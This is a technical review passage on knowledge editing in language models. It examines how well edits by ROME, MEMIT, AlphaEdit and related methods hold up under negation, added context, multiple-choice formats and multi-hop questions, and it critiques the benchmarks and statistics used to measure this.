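*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* offers a more pessimistic explanation for such failures. It compares editing to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes a small change to a model's input to force a chosen output. In the standard example, an image classifier correctly recognises a panda until an attacker adds faint noise to the picture, after which the classifier labels it a gibbon. To a human, the picture looks no more like a gibbon than before, so the attack must have exploited a shortcut in the network.

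An editor changes weights instead of the input, but it also searches for a small change that produces a chosen output. The edit may therefore find a shortcut too, making the model say that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English without changing how the model understands her or her language. The researchers who drew the comparison think this problem threatens the whole locate-then-edit approach, because the objective specifies when the model should produce "English" but not when it shouldn't.

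The analogy gives reason to suspect a shortcut but is not evidence of one. A typical attack has to work on only one picture, whereas ROME computes its edit over several random openings, and the edited model usually still gives the new answer when the question is reworded. Meng and colleagues also found edited models using a new fact sensibly. After GPT-2 XL was edited to place Liberty Island in Scotland, it generated text that put Loch Lomond nearby. A shortcut tied to the subject's name could explain the paraphrase results but not, on its own, the mention of Loch Lomond. Experiments are needed to determine how much edits rely on shortcuts.

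### Negated statements

To find out whether edits respond to the meaning of a sentence, the researchers in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* added the word "not". The edit in their main example changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They combined two forms of the edit with two forms of the test prompt:

- They edited the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" and tested it on "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". The model should answer "English".
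- They made the same edit but tested the model on "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The model should not answer "English".
- They edited the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" and tested it on the negated prompt. The model should answer "English".
- They made the negated edit and tested the model on the plain prompt. The model should not answer "English".

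The experiments covered nine locate-then-edit methods, four datasets and two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model received 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The researchers counted an answer only if the model's generated tokens matched the edit target. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched for MEMIT on Llama 3. MQuAKE is a dataset originally built for multi-hop questions, and Wiki-Counterfact contains false facts based on Wikidata.

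| Dataset | Plain edit, plain prompt | Plain edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

On CounterFact, the model still gave the edit target on 69.4% of the negated prompts. After an edit that denied the fact, it gave the target on 81.5% of the plain prompts. The other methods had similar results, such as 73.1% and 83.0% for AlphaEdit.

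Much of this happens because the plain and negated prompts are identical up to the end of the name "Danielle Darrieux", so they share a key. The negated edit's objective also rewards the model for producing "English" after "is not", without training it to treat English as the wrong answer to the plain question.

The results in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* do not support its conclusion that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, models edited with the nine methods gave the edit target on only 4 to 8% of negated prompts for Llama 3 and 2 to 15% for Qwen2.5. The paper's tables show lower error rates on this dataset than on the others, although its text describes them as usually higher. Even on CounterFact, in more than a quarter of cases, adding "not" stopped the model edited with MEMIT from giving the edit target. Negated edits were still a problem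 on Wiki-Counterfact, where Llama 3 gave the answer that the edit had denied on 34 to 56% of plain prompts.

It is not clear why Wiki-Counterfact differs so much. The edits worked less often there, and the researchers think this reflects a trade-off between forcing an answer and following the meaning of the sentence. But MEMIT's success rate on plain prompts was only about 20 percentage points lower than on CounterFact, while its error rate on negated prompts was 63 points lower. The wording of the prompts or the length of the answers might also contribute.

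The experiment also lacks an unedited baseline for the negated prompts. Before the edit, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" was a true sentence, and English is an obvious language to mention there. The original model may therefore have already produced some of these answers. The baseline matters even more for a second measure in the same study, which counts how often the edit target is more probable than the old answer. For MEMIT on Wiki-Counterfact, this figure was 80.3% on negated prompts, although the model produced the edit target on only 6.2% of them. An unedited model that handled negation perfectly would score 100% on the second measure, because it would give "not English" a higher probability than "not French". A high score after the edit therefore does not show that the edit caused the problem.

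An equally useful comparison would be how often the unedited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". If it often does, it mishandles negation even for facts it learned in pretraining, and the edited fact would be no worse than ordinary knowledge in this respect. If it rarely does, the edited fact is cruder than ordinary knowledge.

The 2,000 accumulated edits may also explain part of the result. To limit interference, the researchers made every method protect earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, and the high scores on plain prompts show that the edits survived. But heavy editing can also harm a model's general abilities, possibly including its handling of negation. Repeating the test after a single edit would avoid this problem. Some of the effect would probably remain, because the shared key would still be present.

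### Judging the new fact true or false

The researchers also tested whether a model would endorse an edited fact when the answer did not contain the edit target. They showed it a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", told it to act as a strict fact-checker, and asked for one word, "True" or "False". If the edit had changed what the model treats as a fact, the answer should be "True". In each cell of the table below, the first figure is the percentage of cases in which the model produced the edit target on the edit prompt, and the second is the percentage in which it answered "True".

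| Model and method | CounterFact | zsRE | MQuAKE | Wiki-Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 98.2 / 64.6 | 95.4 / 64.4 | 96.7 / 32.8 | 77.5 / 60.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 95.6 / 76.5 | 94.2 / 70.9 | 91.4 / 33.5 | 65.4 / 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 93.4 / 37.3 | 96.5 / 48.8 | 69.9 / 14.9 | 58.0 / 13.6 |

In most cases the second figure is much lower. An edited Qwen2.5 usually completed the sentence with "English" and then rejected the same sentence as false. Hase and colleagues had a similar result with a small model, which learned an edited sentence but did not accept it when the words "is true" followed. Their experiment did not show whether larger models would do better, and Llama 3 did somewhat better.

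*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* reports a significant drop for every method, but there are exceptions. AlphaEdit on Llama 3 had no drop on Wiki-Counterfact. In Qwen2.5, EMMET, a method that combines features of ROME and MEMIT, produced the edit target on 38.2% of MQuAKE prompts but answered "True" 74.1% of the time.

The scoring also makes the results look slightly worse than they were. The researchers excluded statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, because the edit had not changed those answers. But they kept statements that the model called true before the edit and false afterwards. Suppose a model rejects 90 statements and accepts 10 before the edits, and afterwards accepts 60 of the 90 and 8 of the 10. This method excludes the 8 and gives a success rate of 60 out of 92, or 65%. For the statements that the edits needed to change, the success rate is 60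 out of 90, or 67%. The effect is small here, but would be larger on a dataset such as zsRE if the model already knew many of the facts.

This test's results are harder to dismiss as an artefact of sentence completion, because the researchers used the models' normal chat format. But they allowed only a one-word reply, so the model could not recall the new fact before judging the statement. They also tested only statements that the edit had made true. A fuller test would include "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French", which the model should now reject, and "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is Spanish", which it should have rejected even before the edit. If the edited model accepted all three, its "True" for English would mean very little.

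## Return of the old answer when the context or question form changes

An edited model can also go back to the answer it gave before the edit. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if it works on a prompt by itself but the old answer returns when certain text comes first. In their example, an edited Llama 3 8B completed "The President of the United States is" with the new name, but gave the old name when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first. People who use an edited model will often supply such text by accident.

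### Rewording, pronouns and doubt

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, tested edits under conditions closer to a conversation than the standard paraphrase test is. They made one CounterFact edit at a time to Llama 2 7B and checked whether the generated text contained the new or the old answer. Each cell below gives the percentage of replies with the new answer, then the percentage with the old one.

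| Prompt | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | 99.9 / – | 99.9 / – |
| Paraphrase | 74.7 / 2.2 | 78.2 / 2.0 |
| Fill-in-the-blank sentence | 66.7 / 8.1 | 73.4 / 5.5 |
| Edit prompt after a passage about the subject | 55.7 / 26.3 | 81.2 / 14.5 |
| Pronoun instead of the subject's name, after the same passage | 21.3 / 34.9 | 39.6 / 27.3 |
| User expresses doubt | 16.9 / 40.7 | 24.2 / 33.9 |

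The passages came from the subject's Wikipedia profile, and the researchers deleted the old answer from them, so the model could not have copied it from there. Pronouns are probably hard for ROME and MEMIT because both methods tie the change to the subject's name. When a pronoun replaces the name, the model has to get the changed value from an earlier mention of the subject.

The figures for prompts in which the user expresses doubt are harder to interpret, because one of the two prompts suggested the old answer and a chat model may give way to an insistent user even on unedited facts. IKE, a prompting method that did well on most of the other changes, gave the new answer only 1.3% of the time when the user expressed doubt.

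In another test, GPT-4 played a user who chatted with a MEMIT-edited model about topics near the edited fact. In 38% of 50 conversations, the model returned to the old answer. In another 22%, it retracted the new answer without settling on either one. One edit changed the author of *Misery* to Richard Dawkins, and the model's answers became confused once the conversation reached Dawkins's work as a biologist.

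Ma and colleagues also found that edits to well-known facts generalised less well. For frequently viewed Wikipedia subjects, ROME's paraphrase score was about 14 points below its average and MEMIT's was about 11 below. The standard datasets contain many obscure facts. In 16% of CounterFact records and 43% of zsRE records, the unedited Llama 2 did not prefer the old answer to the new one. The model has little to revert to in these cases, so tests on these datasets probably understate the problem for facts that people often ask about.

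### Sentences that hint at the old answer

*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of context more systematically with CHED, a benchmark built from 21,782 CounterFact facts. CHED puts a sentence of at most 20 words before the edit prompt. The sentence contains the subject, the old answer, the new answer, or a word that Wikidata links to one of them. An edit counts as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens include the new answer and omit the old one.

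The table shows success rates, in percent, after 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. The examples come from an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. CoRE is the remedy Park and colleagues propose.

| The added sentence contains | Example | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| The subject | Michael Jordan | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| A word linked to the subject | Magic Johnson | 82.2 | 89.0 |
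| The old answer | basketball | 46.4 | 55.4 |
| A word linked to the old answer | FIBA | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| The new answer | soccer | 93.6 | 95.1 |
| A word linked to the new answer | football | 88.0 | 93.2 |

A model tends to repeat what is in its prompt. The unedited Llama 3 gave the new answer 1.3% of the time without an added sentence and 40.1% of the time when the sentence named it. Naming the old answer presumably has a similar effect, so the fall to 46.4% does not mean that half the edits failed because the model recalled the old answer from its original training.

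The drop to 72.7% is better evidence of reversion because the sentence only hints at the old answer, but the result depends on how much text the tester reads. When Park and colleagues checked only the first 10 tokens, MEMIT's score with such sentences was 86.5%. Many of the failures seem to happen after the model has given the new answer. The model may return to the old answer in some of these cases and just mention basketball while discussing Jordan's career in others.

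Hints lowered scores more when they came from the user. In a chat format, with the same 10-token limit, MEMIT's score fell from 86.5% to 73.9%. With a random word in place of the hint, the score was 85.2%, so most of the drop came from the hint's link to the old answer. Park and colleagues suggest that training to please users makes chat models more sensitive to what users write.

CoRE changes how MEMIT computes the value vector. In place of MEMIT's generic openings, it puts combinations of the subject, the old answer and the new answer before the edit prompt, and it adds a penalty when the hidden states differ between these contexts:

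L_prefix = (λ / LD) · Σ_l Σ_{i<j} ‖h(i, l) − h(j, l)‖²

Here h(i, l) is the state at layer l with the i-th context, L is the number of layers included, D is the length of a state and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the prompt followed a word linked to the old answer, the new contexts alone raised the success rate from 72.7% to 80.1%, and adding the penalty raised it to 83.1%. Locality stayed at about 35%, compared with 48% before any edit, so CoRE made the edits more robust without reducing the harm to neighbouring facts.

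Robustness also varies between editing methods. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces a method of the same name, reports average CHED scores of 74.5% for MEMIT, 91.0% for AlphaEdit and 93.7% for SUIT.

### How an edited model can still produce the old answer

If the old association survives a locate-then-edit update, text before the question can bring back the old answer in two ways. The text can change the key at the subject's name, so that the edited matrix returns only part of the change and the new answer's signal is weaker. It can also strengthen the old answer by giving later attention layers another source for it.

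Xie and colleagues found signs of both effects. They added one of three texts before the edit prompt: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, repetitions of it, or a question that contained it, like the one about Joe Biden. After the summary, Llama 3 8B gave the old answer in 55% of cases with ROME, 53% with MEMIT and 73% with AlphaEdit. After the question, the rates were 35 to 38%. The researchers had kept only facts on which a ROME-edited model reverted, so these rates don't estimate how often edits fail in general. That selection may also explain why AlphaEdit did so much worse here than on CHED.

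To find the components responsible, the researchers ran an edited model on the plain prompt but replaced one hidden state with the one from a run that included the added text. Replacing the state at the subject's last token in early layers made the new answer less likely but did little for the old one. Replacing the state at the prompt's last token in later layers made the old answer more likely than the new one. This reversal disappeared when they set the output of certain late attention layers to zero.

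They then looked for attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, whose output pointed to the old answer. Zeroing these heads lowered the old answer's average probability by 16 to 25 percentage points across three models and two editors. The new answer gained 3 to 14 points but remained less likely than the old one in every case. The heads therefore contribute to the reversion, but other parts of the model must contribute too.

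In this experiment, the heads could have copied the old answer from the prompt rather than retrieved it from the model's memory, because all three kinds of added text are directly about the old answer and normally name it. A similar test with a third name in the added text would help to distinguish between these explanations.

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that the old fact survives, because their prompts did not mention it. They used 3,000 edits to train a mask, a fixed pattern of weights to delete from an edited matrix, and applied it to edits not used in training. Deleting 4.5 to 15.3% of the weights in one edited layer made the old answer more likely than the new one for 68 to 82% of those edits, up from less than 8%. A mask shared between thousands of facts cannot contain the old answers, so they must have remained in the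 model.

Their measurements also suggest how ROME and MEMIT hide the old fact. An edit writes an unusually strong signal at the subject's name, and attention in later layers copies it forward. The later MLPs continue much as they did before the edit. With the mask in place during editing, 38% of ROME edits still worked, compared with 98% without it, so Holmov and colleagues go too far in concluding that this exaggerated attention is necessary for an edit to succeed.

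In this account late attention carries the new answer, whereas in that of Xie and colleagues it carries the old one. The two accounts seem to conflict, but attention could do both, depending on the prompt. On a plain prompt, the edited subject is the strongest source, while added text about the old answer provides a competing one.

Once someone has found a suitable prompt, they can recover an old answer without access to the weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a short prefix that brought back the pre-edit prediction for about 80% of edited facts outside its training set. A prefix made of ordinary text did so for about half.

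### Surface compliance

Changing the form of a question can bring back the old answer even without added text. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* reports a multiple-choice test that offered the model the old answer, the edit target and, in some versions, "I am uncertain". The researchers used the term "surface compliance" for cases where a model wrote the edit target in reply to an open question but did not choose it from the list. One edited model wrote that Superman belongs to the "DC Universe" but chose its old answer, "New Gods", in the multiple-choice test.

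The researchers made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct with each of three editors: AlphaEdit, RLEdit (a learned editor trained by reinforcement learning) and UltraEdit (which computes its updates without training a second network). They repeated the choice test with a short passage that supported the old answer, the edit target or a third answer. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model wrote or chose the edit target.

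| Model | Wrote it | Chose it, no passage | Passage for the old answer | Passage for the edit target | Passage for a third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 18.1 | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 | 31.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 53.6 (probable) |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 30.1 |

After edits with RLEdit or UltraEdit, the model could write the new answer but often did not choose it in the choice test. According to the paper's text, both editors scored below the unedited model on that test, but its table shows them slightly above. AlphaEdit had no gap on average between writing and choosing the new answer, though it could still have failed on individual questions. The term "surface compliance" therefore fits RLEdit and UltraEdit much better than AlphaEdit.

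A single passage supporting the old answer cut AlphaEdit's success rate from 79.4% to 5.9%, below the unedited model's 14.0%. Passages also strongly influenced the unedited model, so reliance on context is not unique to edited models.

The researchers conclude that editing makes a model more sensitive to passages that support or oppose the edit target. For supporting passages, their evidence comes from cases of surface compliance, where the edited model had not chosen the target without such a passage and so had more room to improve. In the table, supporting passages raised the unedited model's rate by 55 points and the edited models' rates by 14 to 52.

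Tests on unedited facts give better evidence that editing changes how a model uses context. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5 7B and tested how it weighed passages against its own memory on other facts. When Anand made the edits with a cautious form of LoRA, the model's score on a general knowledge test did not change. But among the quarter of its choices between passage and memory on which it was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

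### Whether multiple choice measures belief better

Free generation can overstate an edit's success because the edit trained the model to produce the exact words of the new answer after a similar prompt. The edit did not train the model to answer "B", so to choose the right letter, the model must apply the new fact in a different task and choose it directly over the old answer. Multiple choice also avoids marking a correct synonym as wrong, and it does not use teacher forcing, which inflates many published scores.

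The main objection is that the list of options includes the old answer. Tests by Xie, Park and their colleagues show that mentioning the old answer is one of the most effective ways to bring it back. A wrong choice may therefore be due as much to the wording of the test as to the edit's failure to change the model's belief.

The order of the options could also affect the result. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) reports performance gaps of roughly 13 to 75% when the options are reordered. This seems to happen mainly when a model is unsure between its top choices, and an edited model may well be unsure between the old answer and the new one. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, order made little difference on average. The unedited Llama 3 chose the edit target 40.7% of the time when it came first and 38.4% when it came second.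 But individual choices can change in opposite directions and cancel out in the average, and this check did not cover edited models.

Other details of the test had larger effects. Adding the uncertain option raised the edit target's share to about 50%, although an extra option should only draw choices away from the others. Leaving out the uncertain replies would explain the increase, if the researchers did so. An irrelevant passage lowered the unedited model's rate from 33.7% to 17.6%. UltraEdit's 37.3% is less than four points above the unedited model's 33.7% without a passage, so the difference is hard to distinguish from the effect of a different template.

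Some of the old answers were hardly beliefs even before the edit. When asked who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, the unedited model answered "Aubert" and wrote a supporting passage that described 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope. The researchers counted an old answer as a firm belief if the model repeated it after reading its own passage, which is an easy test to pass when the passage contains the answer.

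Multiple choice is therefore useful alongside free generation but is a poor replacement for it. An edit that passes both tests has spread beyond its original wording, but one that fails only the choice test may have failed for any of several reasons. One possible reason is that the model favors an option because of its position. Asking each question with the options in both orders, and counting only consistent choices, would rule this out.

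### Editing the same fact again

The researchers also edited the same 1,000 facts in three rounds, first installing the correct answers, then replacing them with false ones, and finally restoring the correct ones. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model chose the current edit target when given no passage.

| Editor | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
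| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

None of the editors returned to its first-round score. UltraEdit fell only three points short, but AlphaEdit fell 23 short. The paper attributes this to residues of conflicting edits that make a fact permanently harder to change, though three rounds cannot show that the effect is permanent. The second-round scores are also hard to compare with the first, because the model may have been less likely to give a false answer even before any editing.

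AlphaEdit's formula suggests a simpler reason for its decline. The method preserves the outputs for keys used in earlier edits, but a second edit to the same fact uses the same key, so the method tries to change and preserve the same output. For one fact in one layer, ignoring the formula's small penalty on the size of the update, the second edit would move the output only halfway to its new value, and the third only a third of the way. Editing several layers would make up some of the shortfall. This explanation assumes that the researchers kept the keys from earlier edits from one round to the next.

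By the third round, each model had also received 3,000 edits instead of 1,000, and cumulative damage from editing could account for part of the loss. To separate the two causes, one could make 2,000 edits to unrelated facts between the first round and a repeat of it. If the scores fell as far, the conflict between answers would not explain the drop.

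## Reasoning from an edited fact

A model edited to name Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft should also conclude that Microsoft's founder attended Reed College, not Harvard. Edited models often fail to draw such conclusions, even when they can recall both the new fact and the other facts needed. Early tests suggested that models hardly ever reason correctly from weight edits. In a study from October 2026, recent chat models often did so when they could write a full reply, although about a quarter of the replies in the study's best case earned no credit.

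### Why one edit should change other answers

"Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?" is a multi-hop question. Answering it takes a chain of facts in which the object of one is the subject of the next:

- before the edit: Microsoft → founded by → Bill Gates → attended → Harvard
- after the edit: Microsoft → founded by → Steve Jobs → attended → Reed College

The edit replaces only the first link. The second link needs no editing because the model learned in pretraining where Jobs studied. But fitting the edit sentence does not guarantee that the model will combine the two links.

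This matters because people often ask about a fact's consequences rather than the fact itself. After a change of prime minister, for example, a user may well ask who the British prime minister is married to.

### Early tests with MQuAKE and RippleEdits

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, built the first large test of this kind. They took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact, and had ChatGPT write three questions about each chain. They then changed one or more facts in each chain. In one case, they changed the creator of the film character WALL-E to James Watt and moved the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. When asked in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered, the edited model should answer Beijing instead of Emeryville, the home of Pixar.

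The table shows the results, in percentages, for GPT-J on 3,000 chains, with the edits for each chain made separately. A chain counted as correct if the model got any of its three questions right. For the last column, the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning.

| Method | Knows every fact in the chain | Multi-hop, direct answer | Multi-hop, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
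| Fine-tuning with capped changes | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After ROME edits, GPT-J could state every fact in 84.6% of the chains but answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions. The fair baseline is the unedited model's 40.5% rather than 100%, because GPT-J was poor at combining even the facts it had learned in pretraining. Reasoning in steps did not help the unedited model, but it more than doubled the edited model's score, to about half the unedited rate.

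GPT-J could manage the steps if it was given the new fact at the right moment. Zhong and colleagues also tested MeLLo, a method that leaves the weights unchanged. It breaks the question into smaller ones and checks each answer against a stored list of edits. When the list held only one chain's edits, GPT-J scored 38.9%, almost the same as without any edits. Its score fell to 14.2% when the list held the edits for all 3,000 chains.

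A second part of MQuAKE uses real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as Rishi Sunak becoming prime minister. On this part, ROME scored 0.3% on direct answers and 11.3% with step-by-step reasoning, while MEND scored 16.0% and 38.2%. The unedited model had scored 34.3% and 46.8% on the old facts. Zhong and colleagues suspect that MEND happens to work well for certain relations, such as head of state, so its lead may not extend to other facts.

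Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of consequences. Their dataset, RippleEdits, has 4,000 edits, half of them recent true facts and half false ones. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The tests check whether the edited model:

- follows logical rules, so that Prince is also a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe
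- combines the edit with facts about the new object, such as the professions of Prince's siblings
- uses the edit when a question reaches Prince indirectly, as in "the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records"
- applies the edit to Prince's full name, Prince Roger Nelson
- still knows his other siblings, such as Tyka Nelson
- still knows unrelated facts about him, such as who his mother is.

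Cohen and colleagues scored only the edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model had already known the necessary facts. Even so, average accuracy for MEND, ROME and MEMIT was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. The edited models consistently passed only the full-name test, with accuracy of at least 86.8% in every setting.

The models did much better when the new fact was in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". Their average score with this method was more than 10 points higher than with ROME on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and 29 points higher on the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the edit rather than from an inability to work out what the fact implied.

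Cohen and colleagues also read 200 of the wrong answers that LLaMA gave after ROME edits. Only 20.5% repeated the old answer, the failure described in the previous section. In 45%, the model avoided answering, for instance by writing that the matter was unknown, and in 34.5% it named something wrong or wrote unrelated text.

On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 37.7% on the indirect questions and 37.9% on questions about the new sibling's own properties, although the indirect questions should be especially hard for it. ROME ties the edit to Prince's name, which "the founder of Paisley Park Records" does not contain, so the model has to identify Prince before it reaches the edited layer. One possible reason for the similar scores is that the right answer to an indirect question is the edit target itself, so a model that produces the target too readily scores higher on these questions and lower on the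 others.

These scores are poorly suited to ranking methods, because each method is scored on a different set of successful edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reran part of RippleEdits in 2026 and found that between 18 and 99 of 100 edits qualified for scoring, depending on the model and method. It warns against comparing the results directly.

Both datasets are now mainly of historical interest as measures of what edited models can do. Tests on them established that a model can repeat a new fact without being able to use it, but the models tested were weak even at reasoning from ordinary knowledge.

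### Reversing an edited relation

Some consequences of an edit only require reversing the edited fact. For example, if an edit makes Nicholas Carminowe Prince's sibling, the model should also name Prince as Carminowe's sibling. RippleEdits includes such reversals in its test of logical rules, where ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. The test also covers other rules, such as working out a person's mother from a sibling's mother, so these scores don't measure reversal alone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because the model stores more facts about them that an edit should change.

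For ROME and MEMIT, the cause is probably the one-directional storage described earlier, since a question about Nicholas Carminowe's siblings does not mention Prince. Fine-tuning has a similar weakness with isolated facts, as the experiment with fictional celebrities showed.

Reversal is also hard to score. If a model is edited to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, the question "Which company did Steve Jobs found?" has at least two defensible answers, so the edited model has not clearly made a mistake if it answers "Apple". Scoring would be clearer if the question named both sides of the relation and the model had to judge whether it holds, as in a medical benchmark discussed below.

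### How the edit target crowds out the right answer

The tests with MQuAKE and RippleEdits counted wrong answers but did not show which answers were competing with the right one. Zhang and colleagues measured this with EVOKE's multi-hop questions. The first three columns below give the average probability of each answer for GPT-J, as a percentage, and the last two give the percentage of questions on which the right answer was the more probable one.

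| Method | Edit target | Right answer | Old answer | Right answer beats edit target | Right answer beats old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.27 | 5.20 | 12.61 | 94.16 | 30.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 42.51 | 8.91 | 8.35 | 25.55 | 73.45 |
| ROME | 41.03 | 17.96 | 3.65 | 34.91 | 80.92 |
| MEMIT | 25.80 | 18.49 | 5.82 | 50.49 | 75.67 |

On questions that require reasoning from the edited fact, a ROME edit raised the average probability that GPT-J wrongly names the edit target from 0.27% to 41.03%. The edit also made the right answer more than three times as likely as before. After the edit, the right answer was more likely than the old answer on 81% of questions, but more likely than the edit target on only 35%.

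The wrong answer wins because all the possible next tokens share a total probability of 1. Suppose an edit raises the model's score for one token and leaves the other scores alone. If that token's probability goes from t to t′, every other probability p becomes

p′ = p · (1 − t′) / (1 − t)

With t = 0.27% and t′ = 41.03%, the factor is 0.59. If the edit would otherwise have given "Reed" a probability of 30% after the university question, "Reed" now gets about 18%, while "Steve" gets 41%. A model that always writes the most likely token therefore begins its answer with "Steve Jobs" instead of "Reed College", which it would have written without the excess.

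The figures in this example match ROME's averages, but they don't prove that GPT-J had worked out the answer. After an edit that moves Spike Hughes to Philadelphia, "cheesesteaks" may become more likely just because it often appears near "Philadelphia" in ordinary text. In either case, a method that reduced the excess probability of the edit target would lead the model to give more right answers without teaching it anything new.

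### Multi-hop questions in an ordinary chat

Ye and colleagues tested whether the result changes when the model can write a full reply. They asked their four edited chat models EVOKE's multi-hop questions as ordinary user messages, without worked examples or a request to reason in steps.

Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored each reply from 0 to 5 for factuality, meaning how well the reply reasoned from the new fact. A reply got 5 if it clearly used the edit to reach its conclusion, and 0 if it relied on the old fact or rejected the new one. The table gives the average scores, rescaled to 0–100.

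| Method | Qwen1.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 33.0 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 25.2 | 9.6 | 21.6 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 49.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 47.4 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |

The highest average score was 65.8, for Qwen3.5 9B after ROME edits. Of its replies, 56.7% got full marks and 24.2% got zero. The unedited models scored below 10 on average, so the new conclusions came from the edits.

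Ye and colleagues explain this as composition. They treat each relation as a function and the answer to a multi-hop question as one function applied to the result of another:

answer = university(founder(Microsoft))

The edit changes the founder of Microsoft to Steve Jobs. The model already learned in pretraining that Jobs attended Reed College. Later training on conversations, including reinforcement learning, taught it to break a question into parts and combine the results. If all three pieces are intact, the edit does not have to teach the model anything about universities for it to answer that Microsoft's founder attended Reed College.

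In a typical successful reply, the model states the edited fact and then reasons from it. For example, after writing that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, it only has to answer an ordinary question about where Jobs studied. According to a second AI judge, the ROME-edited Qwen3.5 worked through the steps in this order in 81.3% of its correct replies, compared with 75% before editing. In the rest, the model usually gave the final answer first, with or without an explanation afterwards.

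Writing out the steps may also make the crowding-out problem less harmful. "Steve Jobs" is the wrong final answer to the university question, but it is the correct first step towards the answer. An edit that makes the model too likely to say "Steve Jobs" could therefore make a one-line answer wrong but still help when the model writes out the steps. This is an inference from the two sets of results, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

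This is the best evidence so far that overfitting in text completion does not necessarily stop a chat model from using an edit. When the same ROME-edited Qwen3.5 had to answer immediately, it ranked the edit target above the right answer on 30% of the multi-hop questions, up from 5% before the edit, and its error rate on same-subject questions was even higher. Editing still caused overfitting, but the chat format allowed the model to reason correctly despite it.

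Part of the improvement over GPT-J was unrelated to chat. In text completion after ROME edits, GPT-J preferred the edit target on 65% of multi-hop questions, more than twice the rate for Qwen3.5. Ye and colleagues also changed several other things when they moved to chat, including the prompt format, the length of the answer and the scoring. Asking the same models for a one-line answer in chat, or letting them reason at length in plain text, would show which change mattered. In the older MQuAKE result, step-by-step prompting more than doubled ROME's score on GPT-J, which suggests that much of the improvement in chat comes from letting the model reason before it answers.

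The use of an AI judge is a smaller concern. Human raters scored 100 of the replies using the same rubric, and their average factuality score was 3.17, against the judge's 3.21, with a correlation of 0.88. But the rubric gives more weight to reasoning from the new fact than to the final answer. In one published example, an edit had changed an official language from English to German, and the question was which language family it belongs to. Both languages are Germanic, so only the wording of the reply could show that the model had used the edit.

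Ye and colleagues think their account is further supported by scores clustering at the two extremes. They take this to mean that the model either completes the whole chain or makes no use of the new fact. The rubric itself probably produces some of this clustering, since it gives 0 to any reply based on the old fact and 5 to any clean use of the new one. Some zeros also came from replies that didn't ignore the edit. In one, the model stated the new fact, then retracted it and answered from the old one.

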